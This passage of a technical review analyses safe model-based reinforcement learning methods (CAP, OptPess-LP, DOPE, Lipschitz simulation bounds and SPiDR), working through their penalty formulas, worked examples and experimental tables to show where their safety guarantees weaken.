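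The 8 under the square root is hard to justify in general. Qian and colleagues quote the standard inequality, due to Weissman and others, in two forms. The simpler form replaces the 8 with a 2, which makes the penalty about twice as large. The tighter form supports CAP's formula for 100 states and would allow an even smaller penalty there. But for very small problems, CAP's penalty can be too low. With two states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and both next states always equally likely, the chance that at least one of the eight errors exceeds its penalty is about 8.5% when there are many visits.

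With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4. After 10,000 visits to every state-action pair, u is 0.114 and the slack is 9,900 × 0.114 ≈ 1,127, although no policy's cost can exceed 100.

| Visits to every state-action pair | CAP's u | CAP's slack | Slack with the tighter inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.114 | 1,127 | 619 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0114 | 113 | 62 |
| 10⁸ | 0.00114 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
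| 10¹⁰ | 0.000114 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

A slack of 1 requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ visits to each pair. At one step per second, that would take about 400 years for each of the 400 pairs. As in Jamieson's analysis, the data required grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

A corollary extends the guarantee to all K episodes of training, with ln(4K|S||A|/δ) in place of the original logarithm. The algorithm solves a new program after each episode, and the permitted failure probability is divided among them. This costs little. For K = 1,000 the slack at 10,000 visits rises from 1,127 to 1,455, and for a million episodes to about 1,720. (The number of visits depends on what happened earlier in training, so a strict proof would also have to cover every possible count, which adds another logarithmic term.)

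The corollary applies only to policies that the program finds, and at these penalties the program finds none. After 10,000 visits to every pair, even a policy that touches nothing in the model has a penalized cost of 1,127, while the budget is 10. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is so conservative that the program "might admit no solutions".

This difficulty does not arise in the work on returns that CAP builds on. MOPO subtracts its penalty from the reward. If the penalty is far too large, the guaranteed return is useless, but the algorithm can still choose the policy with the highest penalized return. When the penalty is instead added to the predicted cost in a constraint, it can rule out every policy.

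Not every state-action pair needs this much data, because the program only needs one policy that stays within well-sampled states. But even a robot that waits at its charging dock, which uses a single pair, would have to record about 130 million steps there before waiting counted as safe under the penalized program. At one step per second, that would take four years.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

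Other algorithms with penalized costs avoid this problem by requiring a policy already known to be safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the designer knows such a policy and its expected cost. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, runs this policy until the policy's penalized cost falls below the midpoint between its real cost and the budget. From then on, the penalized program is sure to have a solution. With high probability, every policy that OptPess-LP runs, from the first episode on, has an expected cost within the budget.

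OptPess-LP can take extremely long to try anything other than the safe policy. In runs of H steps, its penalty per step is (1 + H|S|) √(Z/n), where Z is a logarithm similar to CAP's. With 100 states, four actions, runs of 100 steps and a safe policy that costs 2, it would need about 3 trillion runs of the safe policy first. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented the algorithm and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches.

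Their own algorithm also penalizes costs and requires a safe policy, but it uses the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data and adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions. The part of its penalty that covers errors in the transition probabilities depends on variance, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n for an action whose outcome never varied. In their simulations, the algorithm lost less return during learning than OptPess-LP. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to problems with too many states to count, and proves that the number of runs spent on the safe policy grows only logarithmically. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also combines an uncertainty penalty with a safe fallback policy.

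### Tuning the penalty by feedback

Ma and colleagues instead reduce the penalty until the program has a solution. They replace the theorem's formula with u(s,a) = κ/√n and adjust the scale κ after every episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(C(π) − d))

If the policy's real cost was over budget, κ rises and the next policy will be more cautious. If it was under budget, κ falls. The change is proportional to the gap between the cost and the budget, multiplied by the learning rate α. Ma and colleagues take this rule from control engineering, where a thermostat might raise the heating in proportion to how far the room is below the desired temperature. In the tabular version, they start with a high κ, for example 10, and halve it until the program has a solution. That value becomes the initial κ.

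The safety theorem no longer applies, because nothing ensures that κ/√n is at least as large as the model's error. The initial κ is the first value tried that permits at least one policy. From then on, κ rises only after a policy has gone over budget in the real environment.

The feedback can also move κ in the wrong direction. In large environments, Ma and colleagues estimate the real cost from a single episode. The corridor policy has an expected cost of 14.85, but on the 85% of runs where the robot gets through, the measured cost is zero and κ falls by 10α. There is a 44% chance of five such runs in a row, which would lower κ by 50α even though the policy's expected cost is almost 50% over budget.

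The update does imply a weaker guarantee about the average cost over training. Each unit of excess cost raises κ by α, so the total excess over all episodes is at most the increase in κ divided by α. If α is 0.1 and κ rises from 1 to 11, the measured costs exceed the budget by at most 100 in total. But episodes under budget offset episodes over budget in this total, and the rule sets no upper limit on κ.

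Because κ is a single number, adjusting it also can't correct errors in particular places. If the violations come from the loading bay, raising κ still increases the penalty everywhere, in proportion to 1/√n. The penalty per step then increases less in the bay than in the hallway if the robot has visited the bay more often.

### The gridworld experiments

Ma and colleagues (2021) tested the tabular version on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. The agent can move in four directions, but 20% of its moves slip in a random direction. Each training run has 30 rounds of 500 steps, with a new policy in each round. The reported costs appear to be discounted averages per step, so the limit of 0.1 corresponds to a budget of 10 at the discount factor of 0.99.

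| Penalty scale κ | Final return per step | Final cost per step (limit 0.1) | Policies over the limit, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by feedback | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

Without a penalty, a third of the policies exceeded the limit, although the final policies were within it on average. With feedback, no policy exceeded it, and the final return was almost as high.

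The penalties Ma and colleagues tested are far below what their theorem requires, although they regard the results as confirming it. For this grid, 30 rounds and δ = 0.05, the corollary's formula corresponds to κ = 10.3, about a hundred times the largest fixed value in the table. By the end of training, the agent has visited each state-action pair about 59 times on average, so the theorem's u would be about 1.3, which is more than the largest possible TV error.

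The count of zero violations in all 100 grids is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports that CAP's average return in the first round is above the best that any safe policy can achieve and explains that the initial policy may violate the constraint. The paper also mentions single-episode estimates only for the larger environments, which suggests that the gridworld version uses exact expected costs. If so, its feedback may be more accurate than a real robot would get. With accurate feedback and a κ that starts high, the rule can approach the limit from the safe side. In the experiments, κ fell during training, with some oscillation.

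### Running and racing

The larger tests used two simulated tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, a running robot with six controlled joints earns reward for speed, but its speed also counts as its cost, and the limit is half the speed of an expert trained without constraints. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the track as an image of 64 by 64 pixels and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skids, with a limit of zero.

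A linear program can't list every state of a task like HalfCheetah, so CAP plans with a neural network model instead. For HalfCheetah, it samples 500 sequences of 30 actions, simulates them and keeps the 50 with the highest reward whose penalized cost is within the limit. If fewer than 50 are within the limit, it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost, so the planner returns an action even when no plan meets the constraint. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept and repeats. With a discount of 0.99, the first 30 steps carry 26% of the total weight, so a plan of this length leaves out most of the future cost.

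The penalty is also no longer a bound on model error. For HalfCheetah, u is the largest standard deviation predicted by any of five networks, a measure taken from MOPO. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it "lacks theoretical guarantees", although it often helps. In their tests on 12 standard datasets, the penalized method had a higher mean return than the unpenalized one on 11, but less than half its score on the twelfth. For Car-Racing, CAP measures how much several networks disagree and multiplies the result by 10,000 to bring it to a similar scale. It adds this to the score a network uses to predict skidding, so greater uncertainty makes the planner treat more actions as skids.

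The next table compares CAP with FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian, two constrained methods that learn without a model, and with PPO, a standard method that ignores costs. CAP trained for 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing. "Short" means the same amount of training as CAP, and "long" means 1,000 episodes.

| Method | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over limit | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Episodes over limit |
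|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, κ tuned by feedback | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| CAP, κ = 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| CAP, no penalty | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| FOCOPS, short | 456 | 85 | 0 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 |
| FOCOPS, long | 1,591 | 160 | 203 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, short | 670 | 98 | 0 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, long | 1,437 | 151 | 108 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
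| PPO, long | 2,791 | 297 | 378 | 32.7 | 52.0 | 975 |

Without the penalty, the planner broke the speed limit in 80 of 100 episodes on HalfCheetah. With it, CAP reached about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian with a tenth of the data and far fewer violations. The model-free methods had no violations in their first 100 episodes because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian eventually learned to avoid skidding by standing still.

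It is less clear that the feedback improves safety. Ma and colleagues describe the tuned κ as causing far fewer violations than fixed values, but with κ fixed at 1, HalfCheetah had no violations and Car-Racing had a third as many as with the tuned κ. On HalfCheetah, the tuned κ also started at 1, and its return was a third higher, but 1.7 episodes went over the limit. On Car-Racing, the car skidded in almost half of the episodes with the tuned κ. There, κ started at 0.1 and could only rise, because a measured cost can never be below a limit of zero, and every increase required a skid first.

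## Testing a smoothness-based bound on 525 simulated systems

Most of the slacks so far depend on the total variation (TV) error of the model's next-state distribution. TV is a poor measure of accuracy for the many neural networks that predict a single next state rather than a distribution. Another approach measures the error as a distance and assumes that nearby states lead to similar futures. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of this kind and compares it with the actual error on 525 simulated systems.

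### Tiny errors with a total variation of 1

If the real system is deterministic, a prediction that is only a millimetre off has a TV error of 1. At γ = 0.99, the classical slack is then 9,900 and the tight slack is 99, which is almost the largest possible cost.

Randomness doesn't necessarily help. Asadi, Misra and Littman's *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of an object that jumps left or right at random by a distance c₁, while in the model it jumps by c₂. Unless c₁ and c₂ are equal, the TV error is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is the difference between c₁ and c₂.

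More training doesn't solve the problem either, because a small squared error doesn't imply a small TV error. As evidence, Jiang cites work on models that predict images no real system could produce.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an example from a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, and a bullseye moves back and forth across each one. The model predicts every pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. Even the model with the smallest possible one-step error therefore misplaces bullseyes and produces images unlike any in its training data. Its predictions from those images are worse, and the targets tend to vanish within a few steps. Another model made the same one-step errors on real images but predicted sensibly from its own faulty ones, which made it useful for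 planning. The damage an error does therefore depends on how it affects the model's later predictions.

### From a distance to a slack

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. If a cost function has a constant of 2 per metre, moving the robot by 10 cm changes the cost by at most 0.2.

Jiang applies this idea to the future cost V̂. If V̂ has a Lipschitz constant L, a prediction that is off by a distance ε changes the future cost by at most Lε. The exact formula for the gap then gives a slack of 99Lε at γ = 0.99. But L can be very large and can grow with the horizon. Fan and Ramadge doubt that a finite L exists in general, because a slight push to a robot's leg can decide whether the robot falls. An optimizer adds another difficulty because each policy has its own future costs, so Dann and colleagues assume a single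 constant that covers all policies.

Asadi and colleagues instead derive the smoothness of the whole run from properties of single steps. Their bound covers fixed sequences of actions and assumes the reward function is known. Timor and colleagues add a learned reward and a policy that reacts to the current state, but allow only deterministic transitions.

Restated for costs, their proof starts a real run and a simulated run in the same state. Let e_t be the distance between the two runs after t steps, and let ε be the largest distance between the real and the predicted next state for any state and action. L_f, L_c and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the transitions, the cost and the policy. The two runs are in different states, so their actions differ by up to L_π e_t. These differences in state and action carry over into the next state, multiplied by at most L_f, and the model adds a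 new error of at most ε:

e_(t+1) ≤ K e_t + ε, where K = L_f(1 + L_π)

Because e₀ = 0, repeating this step gives

e_t ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(t−1))

The costs at step t differ by at most L_c(1 + L_π)e_t, plus the largest error ε_c in the model's per-step cost. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up all steps gives the slack

Δ = ε_c/(1−γ) + γL_c(1 + L_π)ε/((1−γ)(1−γK))

The sum is finite only if γK is below 1.

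Timor and colleagues use the L_f of the real transitions, which a designer rarely knows. The same argument works with the model's L_f, and Asadi and colleagues use whichever of the two is smaller. A designer who knows the cost function can then calculate everything in the formula except ε. Because ε is the largest error over all states and actions, measuring it raises the same difficulty as in the classical lemma.

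### A condition that penalizes feedback

With L_f = 1 and γ = 0.99, the condition requires 1 + L_π to be below 1/0.99, so L_π must be below about 0.01. If an action is the distance the robot moves sideways in one step, the condition allows a robot that is 10 cm off course to correct its position by only about 1 mm per step.

Feedback of this kind normally reduces errors. Suppose the robot moves halfway back to its course at each step. An offset s becomes s − s/2 = s/2, so the true growth factor is 0.5. The formula adds the effects of state and action as if they always reinforced each other, so it gives K = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the bound does not apply. A robot that ignores its position has K = 1 and meets the condition, although its errors never shrink.

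If the cost is the robot's distance from its course in metres, capped at 1, and the budget is 10, the true growth factor of 0.5 would give a slack of 196ε, so an error of 5 cm per step would be acceptable. For the robot without feedback, the slack is 9,900ε and the limit is 1 mm per step.

Fan and Ramadge use separate constants for the effects of states and actions. Their example is a moving mass whose state is its position and velocity and whose action is its acceleration. An action hardly changes the state within a short time step. With steps of 0.01 seconds and a deterministic policy, L_π can be as high as about 0.5, compared with 0.005 when a single constant covers both effects.

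They conclude that the condition holds if the time steps are short enough. But if γ stays at 0.99, the horizon stays at 100 steps, so shorter steps make it shorter in seconds. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it lasts only one second. To keep the horizon fixed in seconds, γ has to rise as the steps get shorter, and then shorter steps no longer help. With position in metres and velocity in metres per second, no policy meets the condition for a horizon longer than about two seconds.

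### When errors grow at every step

According to *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), the distance between the runs stays bounded if the constant is below 1, grows at most linearly if it is 1, and can grow exponentially if it is above 1. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same recursion for fixed sequences of actions.

If K = 1.1, a one-micrometre error in the first step can grow by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, to 1.4 cm over 100 steps. Every later step adds a new error. Since γK is 1.089, the formula gives no finite slack. Timor and colleagues leave this case as an open question.

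If costs lie between 0 and 1, the costs of the two runs can never differ by more than 1 at any step, so a designer can partly address this by capping each step's contribution at 1 before adding them up. The next table shows the largest one-step error that keeps the slack within a budget of 10, assuming costs are known and the per-step cost under the policy changes by at most 1 per metre.

| Growth factor K | Largest error by the formula | Largest error with the cap |
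|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 mm | 51 mm |
| 0.9 | 11 mm | 11 mm |
| 1 | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 1.01 | 0.01 mm | 0.29 mm |
| 1.05 | none | 0.0002 mm |
| 1.1 | none | 0.00000001 mm |

The cap helps when K is just above 1, but at K = 1.1 the permissible error is about a tenth of the width of an atom.

Better mathematics can't remove this sensitivity without further assumptions. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that when K exceeds 1/γ, future reward still varies continuously with the state, but the guarantee is much weaker. The difference in future reward between two states is at most proportional to their distance raised to the power ln(1/γ)/ln K. For K = 1.1 this power is 0.105, so halving this bound requires a distance about 700 times smaller. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that no higher power is provable in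 the worst case.

That paper measures growth by the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby runs separate. This is a fairer measure than K because it includes a policy's corrections. At γ = 0.99, separation must stay below about 1% per step for the future reward to have a finite Lipschitz constant. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that the exponent is typically positive in many continuous-control environments, so nearby runs there tend to separate, though not necessarily by more than 1% per step.

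A designer can lower the model's own constant by limiting the network's weights. Asadi and colleagues tried this on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, and trained policies in the resulting models. Intermediate limits gave the best policies in the actual tasks. Timor and colleagues caution that a smoother model may also have a larger one-step error, which can cancel the benefit. A smooth model has to be wrong near any point where the real system changes abruptly.

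### How the bound performed on 525 systems

Each test system consisted of true transitions and rewards, a fixed policy, and a slightly altered copy of the transitions and rewards that served as the model. Timor and colleagues derived the Lipschitz constants mathematically and computed the model's actual errors. They divided the true gap between the policy's returns in the true system and in the model by the bound. A ratio of 1 means the bound is exact, and a ratio above 1 would contradict the lemma.

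In 150 synthetic systems, the transitions and rewards had finite Lipschitz constants everywhere, so the lemma's assumptions held by construction. The other 375 systems came from linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the reward is quadratic. A quadratic function gets steeper without limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole space. Timor and colleagues therefore confined the runs to a bounded region and used the Lipschitz constant for that region. They call these systems linear-quadratic-Gaussian, which usually implies random noise, but all transitions in the test were deterministic.

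| | Synthetic | Linear-quadratic | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 150 | 375 | 525 |
| Ratios above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median ratio of gap to bound | 0.0035 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| Overshoot at the median | 286 times | 29 times | about 65 times |
| Largest ratio | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

A proved lemma should have no exceptions, so the zeros mainly confirm that the proof and the code contain no gross errors. The spread of the ratios is more informative. For the linear-quadratic systems, the ratios are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.001 to 1. The synthetic systems fall into two groups. About two thirds have ratios below 0.01, hardly any lie between 0.01 and 0.5, and the rest are above 0.5, which means the bound is at most twice the true gap. The paper puts this last group at about 25%, although its other figures leave 34%.

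### What the spread means for a single robot

Two robots with the same constants and the same one-step error can be at opposite ends of this range. Suppose the model predicts that a robot without feedback stays exactly on course, and the cost is again its distance from the course in metres, capped at 1. If the real robot drifts 1 mm to the left at every step, its true cost is 9.9, which equals the slack, so the bound is exact. If it instead moves 1 mm to the left on one step and back on the next, the errors cancel, its true cost is 0.05, and the bound is too high by a factor of about 200.

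Asadi and colleagues prove that their bound is exact for the first kind of error, using linear transitions, a linear reward and a model that is off by the same amount in the same direction at every step. Such errors are plausible in practice, since a worn wheel or an underestimated friction coefficient can make a robot's motion differ from the model's prediction in the same direction all day. The bound can therefore be nearly exact in cases less contrived than the two-state worst case for TV.

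Dividing a system's slack by the median overshoot of 29 can badly underestimate its true gap. For a linear-quadratic system with a slack of 40, this gives an estimate of about 1.4. Half of the tested systems had a larger gap than this method would give, and in the worst of them, a slack of 40 would have meant a gap of almost 40. To find the overshoot for a particular robot, the designer would have to measure its true gap, which means running the policy in reality. The 525 systems are also not a random sample of real machines, so even the proportions may be different for real machines.

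The test also used fixed policies. The lemma covers an optimized policy too, as long as its Lipschitz constant is at most L_π, but optimization can produce very steep policies. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar has to pass it on the left or the right, and a tiny change in position may switch the best choice from one to the other, a jump that no finite L_π allows.

Another experiment by Timor and colleagues suggests that more data reduces the slack only slowly. They trained networks to imitate a random neural network with 12 state dimensions and 4 action dimensions, using between 2,000 and 200,000 recorded steps. The mean squared error of the predicted next state scaled as the number of steps to the power −0.11, so halving it takes about 550 times as much data. The error of the predicted reward fell much faster, with a power of −0.96. At 200,000 steps, the fitted curve gives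 a typical next-state error of about 0.3, where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. If costs change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the slack at γ = 0.99 would be about 30 even if errors did not compound. The lemma also requires the largest error rather than an average like this one.

### Costs that jump from 0 to 1

The test concerned returns. The proof also works for costs, but only if the cost has a finite Lipschitz constant L_c, and many safety costs don't. The delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 when it touches a wall and 0 when it doesn't, however close it is. The cost can therefore jump by 1 over an arbitrarily small change in position, which makes both L_c and the slack infinite.

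Safety benchmarks commonly use all-or-nothing costs. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does the same for contact with a pillar. *CRAX* (2026) uses these costs for speeding, touching the ground when forbidden, leaving the permitted area and hitting solid obstacles, but its cost for rising above a height limit grows gradually.

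Optimization makes these jumps dangerous because it can push a policy right up to the limit. If speed earns reward and the limit is 1 m/s, the best policy in the model may travel at 0.999 m/s, with a predicted cost of zero. If the real robot moves 2 mm/s faster than predicted, it breaks the limit at every step, and its true cost is close to 100.

A designer can replace the jump with a ramp, such as a cost that is 1 on contact and falls steadily to 0 at 20 cm from the wall. The ramp is never below the original cost, so a policy that meets the new constraint also meets the old one. Its Lipschitz constant is 5 per metre, which reduces the allowed error at K = 1 from 1 mm to 0.2 mm.

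But the ramp also adds cost when the robot comes close to a wall without touching it. A robot that starts its run by driving through a doorway with 10 cm to spare on each side incurs a cost of 0.5 per step. If this takes 20 steps, it uses up 9.1 of its budget of 10. A narrower ramp adds less cost for near misses but has a larger Lipschitz constant. If the ramp instead started at the wall and rose only with harder contact, light collisions would add almost no cost, and the robot could violate the original constraint.

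Asadi and colleagues found a related limit when they generated 100,000 small random systems with ten states each and compared model error with the resulting error in predicted return. When the reward of a state was its position in the list of states, the Wasserstein distance was a good indicator of the error in return. When rewards were random, it had no advantage over TV. Penalties based on the Wasserstein distance likewise depend on nearby states having similar future costs.

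One result by Fan and Ramadge applies when the model's constant for states is slightly above 1 (below 1.01 at γ = 0.99). It limits only how far the real return can exceed the model return. That is of little use for rewards, but a constraint on costs needs exactly this limit. However, if the cost changes by at most 1 per metre, the first term of their slack is 19,900 × √(2ε), where ε is now the average error. Keeping this term below 10 requires an average error of at most 0.00013 mm. The result also covers only the policy that collected the data, and it still requires a smooth cost.

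Smoothing the cost does not smooth the robot's motion. At the corridor's door frame, a 1 cm difference in position can change the future cost by 100, so the future cost has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10,000 per metre, even if the cost rises gently near the wall. By Jiang's argument, a budget of 10 would require predictions accurate to 0.01 mm. Some methods assume Gaussian noise in the real motion, which makes the chance of getting wedged vary smoothly with the robot's position.

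## Transferring from simulator to robot: the SPiDR algorithm

A physics simulator has adjustable settings, such as friction and motor strength, and designers rarely know which values match the real robot. SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization, trains a policy in many versions of the simulator and adds a penalty to the cost wherever those versions predict different next states. Yarden As and colleagues derived the penalty from a simulation lemma based on the Wasserstein distance and tested the algorithm on two physical robots.

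### Averaging the cost over many simulators

Domain randomization means varying a simulator's settings at random during training. Each choice of settings ξ gives a simulator with its own transition probabilities. The algorithm draws many settings from a distribution μ, which represents the designer's guess about the real values, and trains one policy across the resulting simulators. In a CMDP, it looks for the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost over the simulators is at most d.

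Averaging over the simulators can hide dangerous cases. Suppose their estimates of the chance of getting wedged in the corridor range from 5% to 15% and average 10%. The average cost is then 9.9, so the corridor policy passes. If the real chance is 15%, the real cost is 14.85, even though some simulators were almost exactly right.

Sun and colleagues avoid this by requiring the policy to meet its constraint under every model in a set, which makes the optimization harder. For SPiDR, As and colleagues wanted a method that roboticists could add to their usual domain randomization without rebuilding the training process.

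A three-state example from As and colleagues shows that averaging isn't the only problem. The agent chooses between two actions in the starting state, and it can't leave either of the other two states once it gets there. One of those gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. The table uses γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.01 and the budget from their construction, which here is 50.49.

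| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance in reality | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 52% | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Second | 50% | 51% | 49.50 | 50.49 |

The first action earns more reward and just fits the budget in simulation, so domain randomization chooses it and violates the constraint in the real environment. All the simulators in this example are identical and share the same error, so a stricter way of combining them would not help. Such an example can be constructed however small the error is.

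### The lemma behind the penalty

Let W_ξ(s,a) be the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of simulator ξ and the real robot. Let L_C be a Lipschitz constant for the policy's real future cost V. The lemma is

C(π) ≤ (average simulated cost) + γL_C/(1−γ) × (average of W_ξ)

The last average runs over the simulators and, within each one, over the policy's occupancy there.

The proof follows that of CAP's Cost Simulation Lemma. For each simulator, the gap between real and simulated cost is γ/(1−γ) times the average difference between the expected V after a real step and after a simulated one. Since V is L_C-Lipschitz, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem bounds this difference by L_C × W_ξ(s,a) at each state and action. Averaging over the simulators completes the proof.

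In the three-state example, the states lie at positions 0, 1 and 2. The two final states are one unit apart and differ in future cost by 100, so L_C is 100. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 at the start and zero afterwards, and the start has an occupancy of 0.01. The slack is therefore 99 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.99, which equals the difference between the real and simulated costs in the table.

The bound is looser when the simulators err in opposite directions. If the chance of getting wedged is 5% in half of the simulators, 15% in the other half and 10% in reality, the average simulated cost is right. But each simulator is still wrong by 4.95, and the lemma averages the sizes of the errors, so its slack is at least 4.95.

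### A theorem with a demanding premise

As in CAP, the next step is to move the slack into the per-step cost. As and colleagues define the penalized cost as

c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + γL_C/(1−γ) × max W_ξ(s,a)

where the maximum is over all simulator settings. Their safety theorem states that any policy that solves the penalized problem has a real cost of at most d. The proof is short. The largest distance is at least as large as each simulator's own, so by the lemma the penalized cost is at least the real cost. The solution keeps the penalized cost, and therefore the real cost, within d.

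At γ = 0.99, however, this penalty is 100 times larger than necessary. The lemma averages the distance over occupancy shares, which sum to 1, but the expected cost adds up the penalty with discount weights that sum to 100, so the factor 1/(1−γ) enters twice. A per-step penalty of γL_C × max W_ξ is enough. In the three-state example, this penalty is 0.99 at the first step, which rules out the first action and barely permits the second, the only safe choice. The printed formula gives 99, which rules out both actions. The theorem remains true because a larger penalty only makes the constraint stricter.

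The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The simulators and the real robot share the same costs, rewards and starting distribution, so they differ only in their transitions.
- The future cost has a Lipschitz constant L_C that holds for every policy, in every simulator and in reality.
- The largest Wasserstein distance is finite for every state and action.
- Some policy satisfies the penalized constraint, and the solver finds the best one, with costs averaged over the whole distribution μ and not only over the simulators it happened to draw.

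Finite distances are easy to guarantee because they cannot exceed the size of the space the robot moves in. Feasibility is much harder to guarantee. Even with the smaller penalty, a policy with no simulated cost stays within a budget of 10 only if L_C times the average largest distance is at most 0.10. If L_C is 1, meaning that future cost changes by at most 1 per metre, the simulators must be accurate to about 10 cm per step on average. If L_C is 100, they must be accurate to about 1 mm. If no policy is feasible, the only remedies As and colleagues see are a better simulator or careful learning on the real system.

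A wider range of settings is more likely to include the real robot, but it also includes simulators that are further from it, which increases the penalty because the penalty depends on the largest distance. The theorem does not limit how much return the agent loses as a result. The agent may avoid places that are safe in reality because some simulator models them inaccurately.

### Disagreement in place of the unknown distance

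Nobody can compute this penalty before deployment, because both L_C and the Wasserstein distance depend on the real robot. SPiDR replaces the whole penalty with λυ(s,a), where λ is a number the designer chooses and υ measures how much the simulators disagree. At each step of a simulated run, the algorithm

1. chooses an action and simulates the next state as usual;
2. simulates the same step, from the same state with the same action, in n other randomly drawn simulators;
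3. calculates the variance of each coordinate of the n predicted states and adds these up to get υ;
4. records c + λυ as the cost of the step.

The run then continues from the state found in the first step. Any CMDP algorithm can learn from the recorded rewards and penalized costs, and the rest of the training stays the same.

If half of the simulators predict that a robot will slide 10 cm and half predict 12 cm, υ is 1 cm², or 0.0001 m². If the gap between the predictions grows from 2 cm to 4 cm, υ quadruples, whereas a Wasserstein distance would only double. With n = 1, the variance is always zero, and SPiDR reduces to ordinary domain randomization.

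In one test, As and colleagues mapped υ for a cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. The disagreement grew with the force of the action and was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push decides which way it falls. υ is a sensible warning in such states because many kinds of error have large effects there.

Random transitions distort υ because SPiDR draws only one next state from each simulator, so υ also includes randomness that is the same in every simulator. In the three-state example, the simulators are identical, yet υ is about 0.25 at the start for both actions. The correct penalty of 0.99 then requires λ to be almost exactly 4. With λ = 2, the best policy in simulation picks the first action about half the time and slightly exceeds the real budget, while with λ = 5, no policy is feasible.

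### When disagreement provably covers the error

An appendix to the paper gives conditions under which υ limits the Wasserstein distance. The idea is that if reality resembles a random draw from the simulators, it should be no further from them than they are from one another. The result needs three assumptions. The state space must have a finite diameter D. The KL divergence from the simulators' mixture (the distribution obtained by picking a simulator at random and taking a step in it) must be at most ε, both for reality and for each simulator. Finally, the n sampled next states must always lie at least a distance c₃ from their mean on average, so that υ can't vanish. Then, with high probability,

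W_ξ(s,a) ≤ (2/c₃) υ(s,a) + (4D/3 + 2c₃) ε + (terms that shrink as n grows)

Only the first term has the form of SPiDR's penalty. A larger λ can cover the other terms, because the third assumption also keeps υ from falling below c₃², but the penalty is then large everywhere. If the robot works in a hall 10 m across and future cost changes by at most 1 per metre, the second term alone uses up a budget of 10 unless ε is below about 0.008. The first term is never below 2c₃, so a typical spread of 5 cm adds another 9.9 to the slack even if the simulators are perfect.

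The terms that depend on n are worse. With 100 possible states, 95% confidence and n = 8, one of them alone is about 18 times the diameter, although no distance can exceed the diameter. It takes about 3,700 simulators to bring each of these terms down to the diameter. The formula's value also grows with the number of states, so it gives no finite limit for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

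The KL assumption conflicts with the way many simulators work. If eight equally likely simulators each predict a single next state and all eight predictions differ, the KL divergence between any one of them and their mixture is ln 8, or about 2.1. The second term is then almost three times the diameter. So the appendix explains why disagreement might track model error, but it doesn't give a usable value of λ. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", which is a fair description.

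### Errors that all the simulators share

Suppose every simulator omits the packing strap in the loading bay but otherwise predicts the robot's motion there perfectly. Their predictions agree, so υ is zero and SPiDR adds no penalty. If the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of snagging on the strap at each step, the policy that just meets the budget of 10 in simulation has a real cost of 16.3. Neither changing λ nor enlarging the ensemble helps. The KL divergence in the appendix is infinite here, because snagging has a positive probability in reality but zero probability under the mixture.

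As and colleagues tested SPiDR against differences that the training simulators left out, using a second simulator in place of the real world. In the first five of these six tasks, they changed physical properties that had stayed fixed during training. In the last, they trained on a simple model of a car and tested on a more realistic one.

| Simulated task | Varied in training | Different only in the test |
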